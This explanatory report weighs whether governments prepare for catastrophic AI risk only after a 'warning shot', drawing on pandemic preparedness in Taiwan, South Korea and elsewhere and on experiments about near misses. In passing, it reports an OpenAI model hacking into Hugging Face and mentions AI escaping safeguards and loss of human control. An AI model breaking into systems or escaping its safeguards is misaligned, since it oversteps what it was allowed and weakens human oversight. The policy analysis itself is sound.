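# Whether societies prepare for catastrophic AI risks only after a near miss

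## What it means to prepare only after a near miss

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy believe that governments will not act against the worst AI risks until something goes badly wrong. These risks are mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, or harm on a comparable scale. Preparedness for them means the plans, laws, stocks, staff and skills that a society puts in place before an event to prevent it or limit the harm. People who expect governments to wait may see little point in pressing for new laws before a disaster, and may even start to hope for a small one.

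*Warning shots*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, says many people "take it for granted" that governments will leave society-wide AI risk alone until an AI system goes rogue and people die, as they did at Chernobyl or on 9/11. The post disputes this belief. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a summit in India in February 2026 that the chief executive of an AI company held a similar view. The executive considered a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because it would get governments to regulate, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, in the magazine Noema, quotes a fuller version of Russell's account, in which the executive expects no effective intervention without such a disaster and fears that the alternative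 is a much bigger and perhaps irreversible one later.

Campaigners for stricter AI rules also hear this view from their allies. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), reports that many allies have said "we just have to hope for warning shots", and likens this to the old saying that regulation is written in blood. All of this evidence is anecdotal, and Russell's account is a second-hand report of one unnamed executive's view. It shows that people hold the belief, including some in positions of influence, but not whether the belief is true.

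### Three claims in one belief

The executive's remark conflates two claims. One is that governments will do nothing until a disaster, which makes an event *necessary* for preparation. The other is that a disaster would get them to regulate, which makes an event *sufficient*. If pressed, many people who repeat the belief would probably defend only the weaker claim that an event makes preparation *more likely*.

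The difference affects what people should do. If an event is necessary for societies to prepare, campaigners can draft laws in advance but cannot expect to pass them until one happens. If an event is sufficient, even drafting in advance is optional, since societies will prepare after the event anyway. If an event only makes preparation more likely, there is a case for campaigning before it happens and for having proposals ready when it does.

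One clear case of a society that prepared for a serious danger without an event to prompt it would refute the necessity claim, at least as a general rule, and one clear case of an event with no preparation after it would refute the sufficiency claim. Individual counterexamples, however many, would not refute the likelihood claim. That would require evidence that societies prepare no more often after events than without them.

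The newsletter's *Warning shots* disputes that societies need a catastrophe before they will prepare for AI risks. Its author has watched concern about AI grow for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026, and thinks job losses or public statements by experts could create the political will without one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes that a disaster would be enough. It calls a "Chernobyl moment" a common prediction, then models the race to build human-level AI as a game between rivals. In the model, a limited disaster leaves the race much as it was because each player's incentives stay the same. The disaster changes the outcome only if it is severe enough to make regulators alter those incentives, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause to outsiders. Under some assumptions about how a player rates itself against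 its rival, the disaster speeds the race up. Given its assumptions, the model shows that a disaster may not be enough to make societies prepare, but it cannot show how often governments would in fact respond.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* also argues that people will not recognise an AI disaster as a warning unless they already have some idea of what one would mean. In the essay's imagined case, an AI system in charge of hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients. The first hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on.

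A separate argument concerns what governments *ought* to do. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn* reports that speakers at a technology summit in Singapore in May 2026 urged governments and companies to build in safety before a major disaster. A 2025 article on Just Security, a law and policy site, makes the same case on economic grounds, arguing that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust and stall innovation in the United States. Even if both are right, the prediction that governments will wait could still come true.

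### Disasters, near misses and warning shots

Testing any of these claims requires a definition of "event" that does not depend on how people reacted to it. For the worst kind of event, *Disaster*, an entry in the official vocabulary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), gives such a definition: a serious disruption of how a community or society functions, with human, material, economic or environmental losses. A disaster may strike suddenly, like an earthquake, or build up slowly, like a drought or an epidemic.

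A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster and did not, at least partly by luck. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines it this way, and also found that people take more or fewer risks afterwards depending on how they interpret the escape. The term is broader in workplace safety. Under the ISO 45001 standard, as described in the online encyclopedia of EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace-safety agency, a near miss is any incident that could have caused injury or ill health but did not, whether or not luck was involved. If a pump fails in a nuclear plant and the reactor shuts itself down as designed, the incident is harmless but is not a near miss in the stricter sense. It would be one if the reactor shut down only because an operator happened to glance at the right dial.

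"Warning shot" is the term people in AI safety use most, but they disagree about what it covers. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces its use in the field to Paul Christiano's 2019 article *What failure looks like* and distinguishes two senses. The broad sense covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, while the narrow sense requires disastrous consequences such as mass death. An AI system that tries to break out of its safeguards but is caught before it does any harm fits only the broad sense. The EA Forum's reference entry *Warning shot* uses the narrow sense, defining a warning shot as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by making people worry about the next catastrophe. It suggests "warning sign" for milder cases, which can include even a persuasive book, but notes that people often treat the two terms as synonyms.

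The broad sense is more useful for testing the belief, with one limit added. In this sense, a warning shot is an AI incident, harmful or not, that raises concern about worse ones while there is still time to act. In July 2026 a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Gardels treats the episode as proof that a theoretical worry has become real, and the newsletter's *Warning shots* counts it among the "less harmful" warning shots, though it does not meet the narrow definition.

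If a government prepares after a harmless scare, the claim that preparation requires mass death is false, but the claim that it requires some incident could still be true.

The writer Gwern, quoted at length in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happened that time, so what one person considers a warning shot, another can dismiss as a minor, easily patched bug. Gwern argues that someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot has therefore promised only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. If only the incidents that alarmed people count as warning shots, then warning shots always cause alarm, and the ignored incidents drop out of the record. A fair test has to start from all the disasters and near misses, including those that nobody heeded.

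### Preventing an event and coping with it

"Preparation" covers two kinds of work, which the United Nations defines separately. UNDRR's *Prevention* covers measures that avoid a disaster altogether, such as embankments that eliminate flood risk, rules against settlement in dangerous zones, and vaccination. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017) covers the ability to anticipate, respond to and recover from a disaster, through stockpiles, evacuation arrangements, training and field exercises. A country can do a great deal of one and none of the other, but arguments about AI usually combine them, as does the definition at the start of this section.

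For AI, prevention might mean limits on which systems companies may build or release, while coping might mean incident reporting, emergency plans and better-defended power grids. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says coping is necessary wherever prevention is difficult. It suggests that rival countries and companies share reports of AI incidents, much as competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. It also predicts that work on today's smaller harms will build knowledge that helps with larger ones.

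Writers who fear human extinction value coping much less, because nobody recovers from extinction. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong that supports halting frontier AI development, lists hostility to further AI development among its criteria for an effective warning shot. By that standard, an AI-caused pandemic would fail as a warning shot if a government responded only with better pandemic defences, though a public-health official would call that response a success.

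A strong reaction may also include neither kind of preparation. Another essay titled *Warning shots*, on the EA Forum, cites Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. It hurt nobody, but it shocked Americans and led to a burst of policy and funding, nearly all of it meant to accelerate American research.

### The four possible outcomes

With those terms fixed, any danger falls into one of four cells, depending on whether an event came first and whether society prepared.

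| | Society prepared | Society did not prepare, or barely |
|---|---|---|
| **An event came first** | Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl (1986): within five months, states adopted treaties on early notification and mutual assistance | Pandemics after COVID-19: few new defences, and risky virus research went on |
| **No event came first** | Nuclear weapons in orbit: the Outer Space Treaty (1967) banned them before any state had stationed one there | An AI catastrophe in the United States, as of April 2026: no law for responding to one |

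People who believe that societies prepare only after a near miss cite Chernobyl. After a reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine and fallout drifted across Europe, governments soon accepted a new duty to warn their neighbours.

COVID-19 is the usual counterexample to the claim that a near miss is sufficient to make societies prepare. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts the toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths and notes how little societies have since spent on protective equipment, wastewater monitoring or cleaner indoor air. Those measures would help societies cope with a pandemic. On preventing one, *Will there be warning shots?*, from the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, looks at gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more contagious in the laboratory. It reports that as of August 2025 such work continued "largely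 unfettered" around the world, although the United States was inclined to stop funding it. Both sources advocate a halt to advanced AI, and stressing the failure helps their case. Societies have also spent something on preparation, so how much COVID-19 weakens the sufficiency claim depends on how much preparation a person demands.

The Outer Space Treaty is evidence against the claim that societies prepare only after a near miss, though weaker evidence than it first appears. No weapon had ever fallen from orbit, but five years earlier the Cuban missile crisis had brought the same governments close to nuclear war, and that scare had already pushed them into arms control. A defender of the claim can say that the near miss happened in a related area.

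The example in the last cell comes from The Progressive's opinion piece *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), which found policies for the ongoing oversight of AI but no proposed legislation or emergency mechanisms for a crisis. The piece describes the United States about three months before the Hugging Face incident.

Single examples can refute the necessity and sufficiency claims. The likelihood claim needs counts. Let *a* be the number of dangers in the top left cell, *b* the top right, *c* the bottom left and *d* the bottom right. Necessity requires *c* = 0 and sufficiency requires *b* = 0. The likelihood claim requires only that

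*a* / (*a* + *b*) > *c* / (*c* + *d*)

Nobody can fill in these numbers reliably. Historians write about disasters that led to famous laws, so *a* is well documented, while near misses that everyone ignored tend to be missing from *b*, which makes events look more effective than they are. Dangers that nobody prepared for and that never struck are almost never recorded in *d*, which biases the comparison the other way. Successful prevention is also easy to forget, since nothing happened. Even accurate counts would leave the cause uncertain, because events strike more often where the danger is greater, and a great danger might have led to preparation anyway.

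### Catastrophic AI risk and its missing precedent

The two broad types of catastrophic AI risk are misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person or state uses AI to do harm on a scale that was previously out of reach. The most discussed cases are a model helping someone to develop a dangerous pathogen and AI-written malware crippling a financial system or a power grid. Russell, in Gardels, describes loss of control as the point at which an AI system can achieve its objectives even if they are not what people want, and "we no longer have a say in what happens". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates recoverable catastrophes from existential ones, such as extinction, from which humanity could not recover.

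Concern about these outcomes is common among people who build AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" result, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. These figures are personal judgements, with no past cases to check them against.

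Parts of the danger have precedents. Pandemics have killed millions. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 caused fuel shortages across the southeastern United States. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. But nobody has lived through a lasting loss of control to a machine, and people may learn little about it from small failures. If Anyone Builds It contrasts AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, and to build a safer one. AI companies cannot trace a model's misbehaviour in that way, so they retrain the model until the misbehaviour becomes rare. Danger also does not grow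 in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

The newsletter's *Warning shots* treats the lack of a precedent as grounds for hope. It argues that politicians could wait for most past disasters because their own lives were not at stake, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Once they understand this, they should treat the risk as they would a possible war. The best comparison it offers is nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments understood before the first detonation. One reader replied that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional and that abstract predictions seldom change them. On this view, people do need a visceral warning, but a vivid enough scenario might work in place of a real incident.

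## How past outbreaks changed readiness for the next one

COVID-19 came close to a natural test of whether an event makes societies more likely to prepare for the next one, because it struck many countries at once and only some of them had faced a similar disease before. Its virus is closely related to the one that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia that spread from southern China to 28 other countries and territories in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 people. Another coronavirus disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), broke out in South Korea in 2015. Most governments had little or no experience of either disease when reports of a new pneumonia came out of Wuhan in December 2019.

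### Taiwan after SARS

The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 37 SARS deaths in Taiwan. Other counts are higher, and *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020) puts the toll at 73. The government took the controversial step of locking down a whole hospital in Taipei. Central and local officials had overlapping powers, and Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, got little information or help from outside.

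Taiwan then amended its Communicable Disease Control Act. The act gives the health ministry sole power to declare a public-health emergency and provides for one command centre to coordinate the other agencies. Taiwan also set up a network of designated hospitals with 21,000 isolation beds and another 1,100 in negative-pressure rooms, where the airflow keeps germs from escaping. Medical institutions must hold enough protective equipment for 30 days of an epidemic, according to *Personal protective equipment stockpile practices*, a 2025 review of national reserves.

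Taiwan used these arrangements within weeks. On 31 December 2019 it warned China and the WHO that the new disease might spread between people, and its health officers began boarding direct flights from Wuhan to check passengers for fever. Chinese officials did not confirm spread between people until 20 January. Taiwan opened its command centre that day, a day before its first confirmed case. It barred Wuhan residents on 23 January, banned mask exports on 24 January and barred all Chinese visitors on 6 February. Stanford FSI's *How Taiwan Used Big Data, Transparency and a Central Command* counts 124 measures in about five weeks.

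Taiwan's government had 44 million surgical masks and 1.93 million N95 masks (close-fitting filter masks) in stock before the first COVID-19 case, according to *Maintaining mask stockpiles in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chiang, Chiang and Chiang, 2020). Daily output rose from 2.4 million masks on 22 January 2020 to 13 million in early March because the government paid for new production lines, so quick decisions mattered as well as old reserves. With 2.71 million visitors from mainland China in 2019, Taiwan had seemed likely to have the world's second-highest number of cases, according to *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan*, but it had recorded 395 by 17 April.

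### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had only three SARS cases and no deaths. In 2007 its disease control agency, the KCDC, added a division for public-health crises, but the country was still unprepared when MERS arrived eight years later.

A businessman returned to South Korea from Bahrain on 4 May 2015, then fell ill and went to three hospitals, where nobody suspected MERS. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Five patients accounted for 153 of the infections, most of which happened inside hospitals, and nobody knew which hospitals were safe. Kim (2022) describes the response in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*. In July the National Assembly set up a special committee, which held nine hearings and questioned the directors of the affected hospitals, and in August the Assembly asked state auditors to investigate. The auditors found that officials had begun tracing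 infections late and stopped too early, according to *Infectious disease-related laws*. Medical experts urged the country to copy the American system of emergency use authorisation, which lets a regulator allow unapproved medical products during an emergency.

The South Korean government's reform plan had 48 tasks (Witek and Schwartz, 2022, *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*). The KCDC gained wider powers and a 24-hour operations centre. Amendments to the infectious-disease law required officials to publish patients' movements, let them compel people to be tested, and gave people in isolation paid leave (*COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*). The budget for infectious disease and quarantine rose from $58 million to $135 million in 2016, and about half of it went to research and development, including work on test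 kits (Lee, 2020, *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*).

The change that mattered most in 2020 was the earlier addition of two clauses to the regulations under South Korea's Medical Device Act. The clauses let regulators skip the usual examination of a test kit during an emergency, so approval could take one or two weeks instead of several months, according to *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea*. The authorities first used them in August 2016, for MERS and Zika tests.

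Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, South Korea's KCDC called in about 20 biotech companies, shared what it knew about the virus and promised fast approval. A prototype was ready a week after the first meeting, and more than 100 laboratories cross-checked the kits. According to Lee, the first kit was approved on 4 February 2020 and three more by 27 February. The United States also authorised its first COVID-19 test on 4 February. But by 25 February the United States had tested 425 people, while South Korea had tested more than 35,000, according to congressional hearing figures quoted by Kim.

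This case shows each step from the outbreak to the result. Korean officials had no fast approval process for tests in 2015, experts asked for one because of MERS, the government created it, and the KCDC used it in the next outbreak. *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that many experts still thought the preparations insufficient because the country had not built the specialised infectious-disease hospitals and the KCDC remained under the health ministry.

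### The SARS imprint study

Two success stories could be coincidence. Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, looked for the same pattern across 178 countries and territories. They left out mainland China, where the outbreak was already severe. SARS had infected people in 28 of the 178 places and killed people in 10. They measured public attention with Google's index of searches for "SARS" and "coronavirus" from 20 to 31 January 2020. COVID-19 was still almost entirely confined to China then. Only 25 of the places had confirmed a case by the end of January, and none had more than 19.

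The search index for "SARS" averaged 2.6 points across the whole sample. After adjusting for GDP, population, local COVID-19 cases and trade with China, it was 5.8 points higher in places that had seen SARS cases than in the rest, and 14.4 points higher in places that had seen SARS deaths. For "coronavirus", which averaged 9.2 points, the gaps were 11 and 17 points, and they widened slightly when Ru and colleagues also adjusted for differences between continents. In places without SARS deaths, searches picked up only in early March, after the disease had spread widely outside China. Investors showed a similar delay, with share prices reacting in late January in countries that SARS had hit and in late February elsewhere, according to *What Do We Learn from SARS-CoV-1 to SARS-CoV-2* (2020).

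For governments, Ru and colleagues used an Oxford University database that records when each of 142 countries adopted six kinds of restriction. They counted only the strictest level of each, such as closing all schools. A country enters the analysis on the day of its first confirmed case and leaves it on the day the restriction takes effect. The model is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*L* + *β*₂*LD* + *β*₃*D* + controls)

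Here *h*(*t*) is the rate at which governments that have not yet adopted a measure adopt it on day *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline rate common to all countries. *L* is the logarithm of one plus the number of confirmed cases, and *D* is 1 for countries with SARS deaths and 0 for others. If *β*₂ is positive, governments with SARS experience responded more strongly to rising case numbers. For school closures, *β*₁ was 0.602 and *β*₂ was 0.738. Each time cases grew about 2.7-fold, the adoption rate rose by a factor of 1.83 in countries without SARS deaths and 3.82 in countries with them.

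*β*₂ was positive and statistically significant for all six measures, but the working paper miscalculates the percentages. Ru and colleagues divide exp(*β*₂) by exp(*β*₁) and read the quotient as a percentage increase, so they report a quotient of 0.65 for public events as "65% higher". The extra effect in a model of this form is exp(*β*₂) − 1, which gives smaller but still substantial percentages.

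| Measure | Extra effect of rising cases in countries with SARS deaths, as printed | Recalculated from the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Closing all schools | 115% | 109% |
| Closing workplaces | 195% | 172% |
| Cancelling public events | 65% | 36% |
| Limiting gatherings | 119% | 39% |
| Restricting domestic movement | 126% | 87% |
| Banning international travel | 143% | 75% |

These figures do not translate into days of delay. They describe how sharply governments reacted as their own outbreaks grew.

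The working paper also reports that countries with SARS deaths had about 59% fewer confirmed COVID-19 cases per head between March and May 2020, and a mortality rate about 25% lower. This is the weakest part of the study because it compares simple averages without adjusting for other differences between countries. The mortality rate is also deaths divided by confirmed cases, so a country could lower it just by testing more people. The abstract of the revised version, which Ru and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2021, kept the findings on attention and government speed and added that people in SARS countries complied better with distancing rules, but it no longer mentioned cases or deaths.

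The main result also depends on a small number of countries. It held when Ru and colleagues left out Asia, but only three of the remaining places had SARS deaths: Canada with 43, and France and South Africa with one each. A single death in 2003 seems unlikely to have shaped French policy 17 years later, and France was among the countries that COVID-19 hit hardest in the spring of 2020. Counting every country with a SARS case as experienced is little better, because that includes Italy, Britain and the United States. South Korea had no SARS deaths, so the main comparison treats the country that learned most from MERS as inexperienced, which probably makes the effect of experience look smaller than it was.

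### Faster laboratories in China

China suffered more from SARS than any other country, with more than 5,300 cases and 349 deaths on the mainland. The country took 127 days to get from the first identified case of SARS to national emergency measures, and 44 days for COVID-19, according to *Initial Public-Health Emergency Response to SARS and COVID-19 Pandemics in Mainland China* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

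| Stage | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First identified case to hospital report | 19 days | 19 days |
| Hospital report to isolating and sequencing the virus | 99 days | 12 days |
| Sequencing to national emergency measures | 9 days | 13 days |
| Total | 127 days | 44 days |

All of the improvement came from the laboratories. After SARS, the Chinese government had invested in identifying pathogens, and Chinese scientists, who had at first mistaken SARS for chlamydia, a bacterial infection, now had experience with a new coronavirus. But sequencing technology also advanced enormously between 2003 and 2020, and would have done so without SARS.

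Hospitals took exactly as long to report COVID-19 as they had taken to report SARS, although the post-SARS reforms had included a system for reporting infectious diseases directly to the authorities. Zhu and colleagues blame gaps in the training of medical staff and local officials, and note that the authorities in Wuhan punished doctors who tried to raise the alarm.

### Toronto's care homes

SARS killed 44 people in and around Toronto, more than in any other city outside Asia. Canada responded by founding a national public health agency in 2004, and Ontario founded a provincial one. Toronto's hospitals wrote detailed procedures for isolating patients and trained staff to use protective equipment, and they felt ready when COVID-19 arrived. Think Global Health, an online magazine, nevertheless judged in July 2020 that the city's record was "by no means exceptional". By then Canada had almost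 9,000 COVID-19 deaths in a population of 38 million.

Four in five of those deaths were linked to nursing and retirement homes. SARS had spread mainly inside hospitals, so in 2020 Canadian hospitals hurried to free beds, many of which they never needed for COVID-19 patients. The virus spread through care homes instead, and by late April the army had sent more than 1,600 doctors, nurses and other personnel to help. "Because we were so focused on hospitals, we neglected these other important settings," the epidemiologist Ashleigh Tuite told the magazine. But David Naylor, a Canadian expert on pandemic control cited by Ru and colleagues, thought the experience of SARS had helped Canada greatly. Ru and colleagues also point out that the United States had about twice as many confirmed cases per person as Canada.

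Some of what Canada built after SARS had decayed. Many of the masks in the national reserve had expired, and Ontario was still tracking cases with software from 2004 while laboratories sent results by fax.

### Influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

The H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 reached far more countries than SARS, and Witek and Schwartz cite an estimate of 284,500 deaths worldwide. But the illness was mild for most people, with a death rate of around 0.02%. Afterwards, the American health department published a long list of improvements, and in 2015 the Department of Homeland Security warned that a future pandemic could bring shortages of protective equipment and ventilators, because demand in 2009 had exceeded supply. Although the government recognized this risk, it never replaced the more than 85 million N95 masks it had handed out during the pandemic.

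Ebola frightened Americans more, though it spread to only two people inside the country. In one poll, they ranked it the third most urgent health problem facing the United States. In response, the White House set up an office for pandemic threats and wrote a step-by-step handbook for responding to them. Little of this preparation was still working when the country needed it in 2020. The next administration had closed the office in under two years, and it did not follow the handbook.

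Britain designed its stockpile of protective equipment for an influenza pandemic, according to *Personal protective equipment stockpile practices*. British planners were already concentrating on influenza before 2009, so the mild pandemic that year at most confirmed their choice. Countries that plan for influenza can still do well against a coronavirus. Australia and New Zealand also built their stockpiles for influenza, and both had very few COVID-19 deaths in 2020, partly because they are islands and closed their borders.

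In West Africa, Ebola killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016. Sierra Leone, one of the worst-hit countries, declared a state of emergency in March 2020, a week before it confirmed its first COVID-19 case. One would expect such early action from a country with recent experience of an epidemic. It is much harder to tell whether it saved many lives. West Africans are young on average, which protected them against COVID-19, and sparse testing left many deaths out of the official figures. The low recorded death tolls are therefore poor evidence that Ebola had prepared the region.

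### Experience or other advantages

Taiwan and South Korea had advantages besides the memory of past outbreaks. Taiwan already had 764 negative-pressure rooms during the SARS outbreak, according to *Control Measures for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) in Taiwan* (2003), and its disease-control law and agency both date from 1999, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*. Lin and colleagues attribute Taiwan's caution to its exclusion from the WHO and its suspicion of China as well as to SARS. That suspicion could have led Taiwan to doubt reassuring news from Wuhan even without the memory of SARS. For South Korea, Witek and Schwartz point to trust in authority, a communitarian culture and the habit of wearing masks against air pollution.

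The imprint study adjusts for trade with China and for continent, but not for any of these. Geography might also explain part of the gap in Google searches. SARS spread along the travel routes out of China, so the places it reached in 2003 were also places where people had reason to worry in January 2020.

Comparing a country with its own past avoids much of this difficulty. South Korea had much the same culture and neighbours in 2015 as in 2020, and it was already rich and well governed. It handled MERS badly and COVID-19 well, at least at first, and most of what changed in between was a response to MERS. SARS had led to one new division in an agency after causing three cases and no deaths in the country in 2003, whereas MERS killed 38 people and led to new laws, a much larger budget and fast approval of tests.

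This supports the claim that an event makes preparation more likely, and it suggests that the event can be far smaller than the mass death that pessimists about AI policy tend to have in mind. Taiwan, South Korea and Canada overhauled their defences after outbreaks that killed a few dozen people each, or somewhat more on the higher counts for Taiwan. The death toll alone does not explain the response, because the 2009 pandemic killed many times more people and changed much less. SARS and MERS were unfamiliar, killed a large share of the people who caught them, and made hospitals dangerous.

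### Preparing for the last threat

COVID-19 was an easy test of whether experience of one outbreak helps with the next. It resembled SARS in its virus, its symptoms and the way it spread, which is why Ru and colleagues chose SARS for their study. A country that had learned only how to fight SARS would still have been better prepared for COVID-19. Strong results for two such similar diseases cannot show that experience of one danger prepares a society for a very different one.

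The American and Korean rules on emergency authorisation suggest that societies often learn narrow lessons from outbreaks. The American rule dates from the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. About 10,000 people who may have been exposed needed preventive antibiotics, and federal health officials gave confusing advice about which drugs to take and for how long. In response, a 2004 law let the government authorise unapproved drugs, vaccines and tests in an emergency. Planners in 72 metropolitan areas then prepared to get antibiotics to everyone who needed them within 48 hours. Congress revised the law after Hurricane Katrina and again after the 2009 pandemic, which had exposed a lack of tests for new infections. Both times it widened the range of emergencies covered and strengthened the mass distribution of drugs, as Kim shows.

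The Korean rule came out of an outbreak that officials had ended by finding and isolating the sick, without a drug or vaccine. It could be used to authorise medical devices such as test kits, but not new vaccines. Kim argues that this explains why South Korea tested quickly and vaccinated late, while the United States did the reverse. The argument is persuasive for testing, but for vaccines it leaves out an obvious alternative explanation, which is that American companies were making some of the first ones. Still, each country did well at the task it had learned in its last emergency, even though the American rule already formally allowed for tests.

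Some preparations proved more flexible. South Korea used its new approval rule for Zika, a mosquito-borne virus not closely related to MERS, and its stockpile holds equipment for eleven diseases. Its drive-through testing centres, which other countries copied, grew out of a 2018 discussion about handing out antidotes after a bioterrorist attack. Zhu and colleagues found in a companion study that China responded five days faster to a new bird flu, H7N9, in 2013 than to COVID-19, even though COVID-19 was much more like SARS. Laboratories, legal powers and command centres can help against many kinds of outbreak. The assumption about where the next outbreak would do its damage transferred badly, as in Toronto's hospitals.

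For AI, this implies that the kind of incident matters as well as its size. After a large AI-enabled cyberattack, a government might have better-defended networks and faster incident reporting. Faster reporting would help in almost any AI emergency, but better-defended networks would do little against a model that helped someone build a pathogen.

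## Why some near misses alarm people and others reassure them

SARS and MERS killed people, so nobody could take them as proof that the defences had held. A close call that hurts nobody is more ambiguous. When a hurricane turns away from a city at the last moment, residents may conclude that the city almost flooded, or that storms there tend to miss. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls an escape a vulnerable near miss if people see it as a disaster that almost happened, and a resilient near miss if they see it as evidence that they can withstand the danger. The labels describe how people interpret an event, so neighbours can see the same storm as different kinds of near miss.

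People who expect an AI near miss to frighten governments into action assume that governments will see it as a "vulnerable" near miss, meaning a disaster that almost happened. Experiments suggest that people don't usually see a near miss this way when nothing visible goes wrong.

### Experiments on lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate Chris, a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. Under time pressure, Chris skipped a peer review and did not investigate a possible design flaw (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, *How to Avoid Catastrophe*). Chris made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In the first, the mission went smoothly. In the second, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because of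 where the sun happened to be. In the third, the sun was in the wrong place and the mission failed.

Dillon and Tinsley report in *Management Insights* (2008) that participants rated a manager named Chris about as highly when luck saved his mission as when it had no problems. They rated him significantly differently from both when he lost the spacecraft, and considered him more deserving of promotion when he was lucky than when he was unlucky. An organisation that judges its managers this way will promote some of them for taking bad risks, and will not investigate a flaw until it causes a loss.

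In further studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also change what people do next. Students ran the daily operations of a simulated rover whose wheels could fail, and their payoffs depended on their decisions. Everyone saw the same data on past failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Its members felt safer at the same estimated risk, without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people calculate probabilities by following rules, whereas the feeling of danger comes from the memories and associations a situation brings to mind, which are pleasant after a series of near misses.

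Near misses can also reassure people about natural hazards. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) describes experiments in which people who had information about a past near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance and less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. The effect on evacuation remained strong when the experimenters varied the stated probability of damage. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters also chose less insurance after a near miss, and some participants chose none.

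Tinsley and colleagues then looked for a way to reverse the effect, using decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that *did not occur* took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that *almost happened* took more precautions. Suppose two residents of a street live through the same storm. One remembers that nobody was hurt, and the other remembers that a tree crushed a parked car a minute after the driver got out. The second resident is more likely to leave before the next storm.

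Harmless near misses seem to reassure people by lifting their mood. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) compared people who read about a harmless near miss, a near miss with visible bad consequences, or no near miss. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, and the more optimistic people took fewer precautions. Appetite for risk was the same in all the groups.

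These results are consistent, but they come from a small group of researchers using invented scenarios. Reading about a storm is much less frightening than living through one, so the experiments may understate how often a real near miss alarms people. The experiments also test individuals, while governments and companies decide in groups. Dillon considers it an open question which interpretation a group adopts when some members have had a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one.

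### What a near miss should teach

Feeling reassured after a near miss is not obviously a mistake. If a bridge survives an earthquake, engineers have reason to trust it more. Whether a near miss is good or bad news depends on how much it reveals about the frequency of close calls and how much about the strength of the defences.

Suppose a system is either fragile or robust, and nobody knows which. A fragile system has a 10% chance of a close call each year, and 50% of its close calls become disasters. A robust system has a 2% chance of a close call each year, and 5% of its close calls become disasters. An observer starts out considering the two equally likely and updates with Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how likely it made the observed events.

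| What the observer records for the year | Chance if fragile | Chance if robust | Probability of "fragile" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close call | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| A near miss | 5% | 1.9% | 72% |
| A disaster | 5% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Only "no disaster" | 95% | 99.9% | 49% |

For the near miss, the calculation is

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.019) ≈ 0.72

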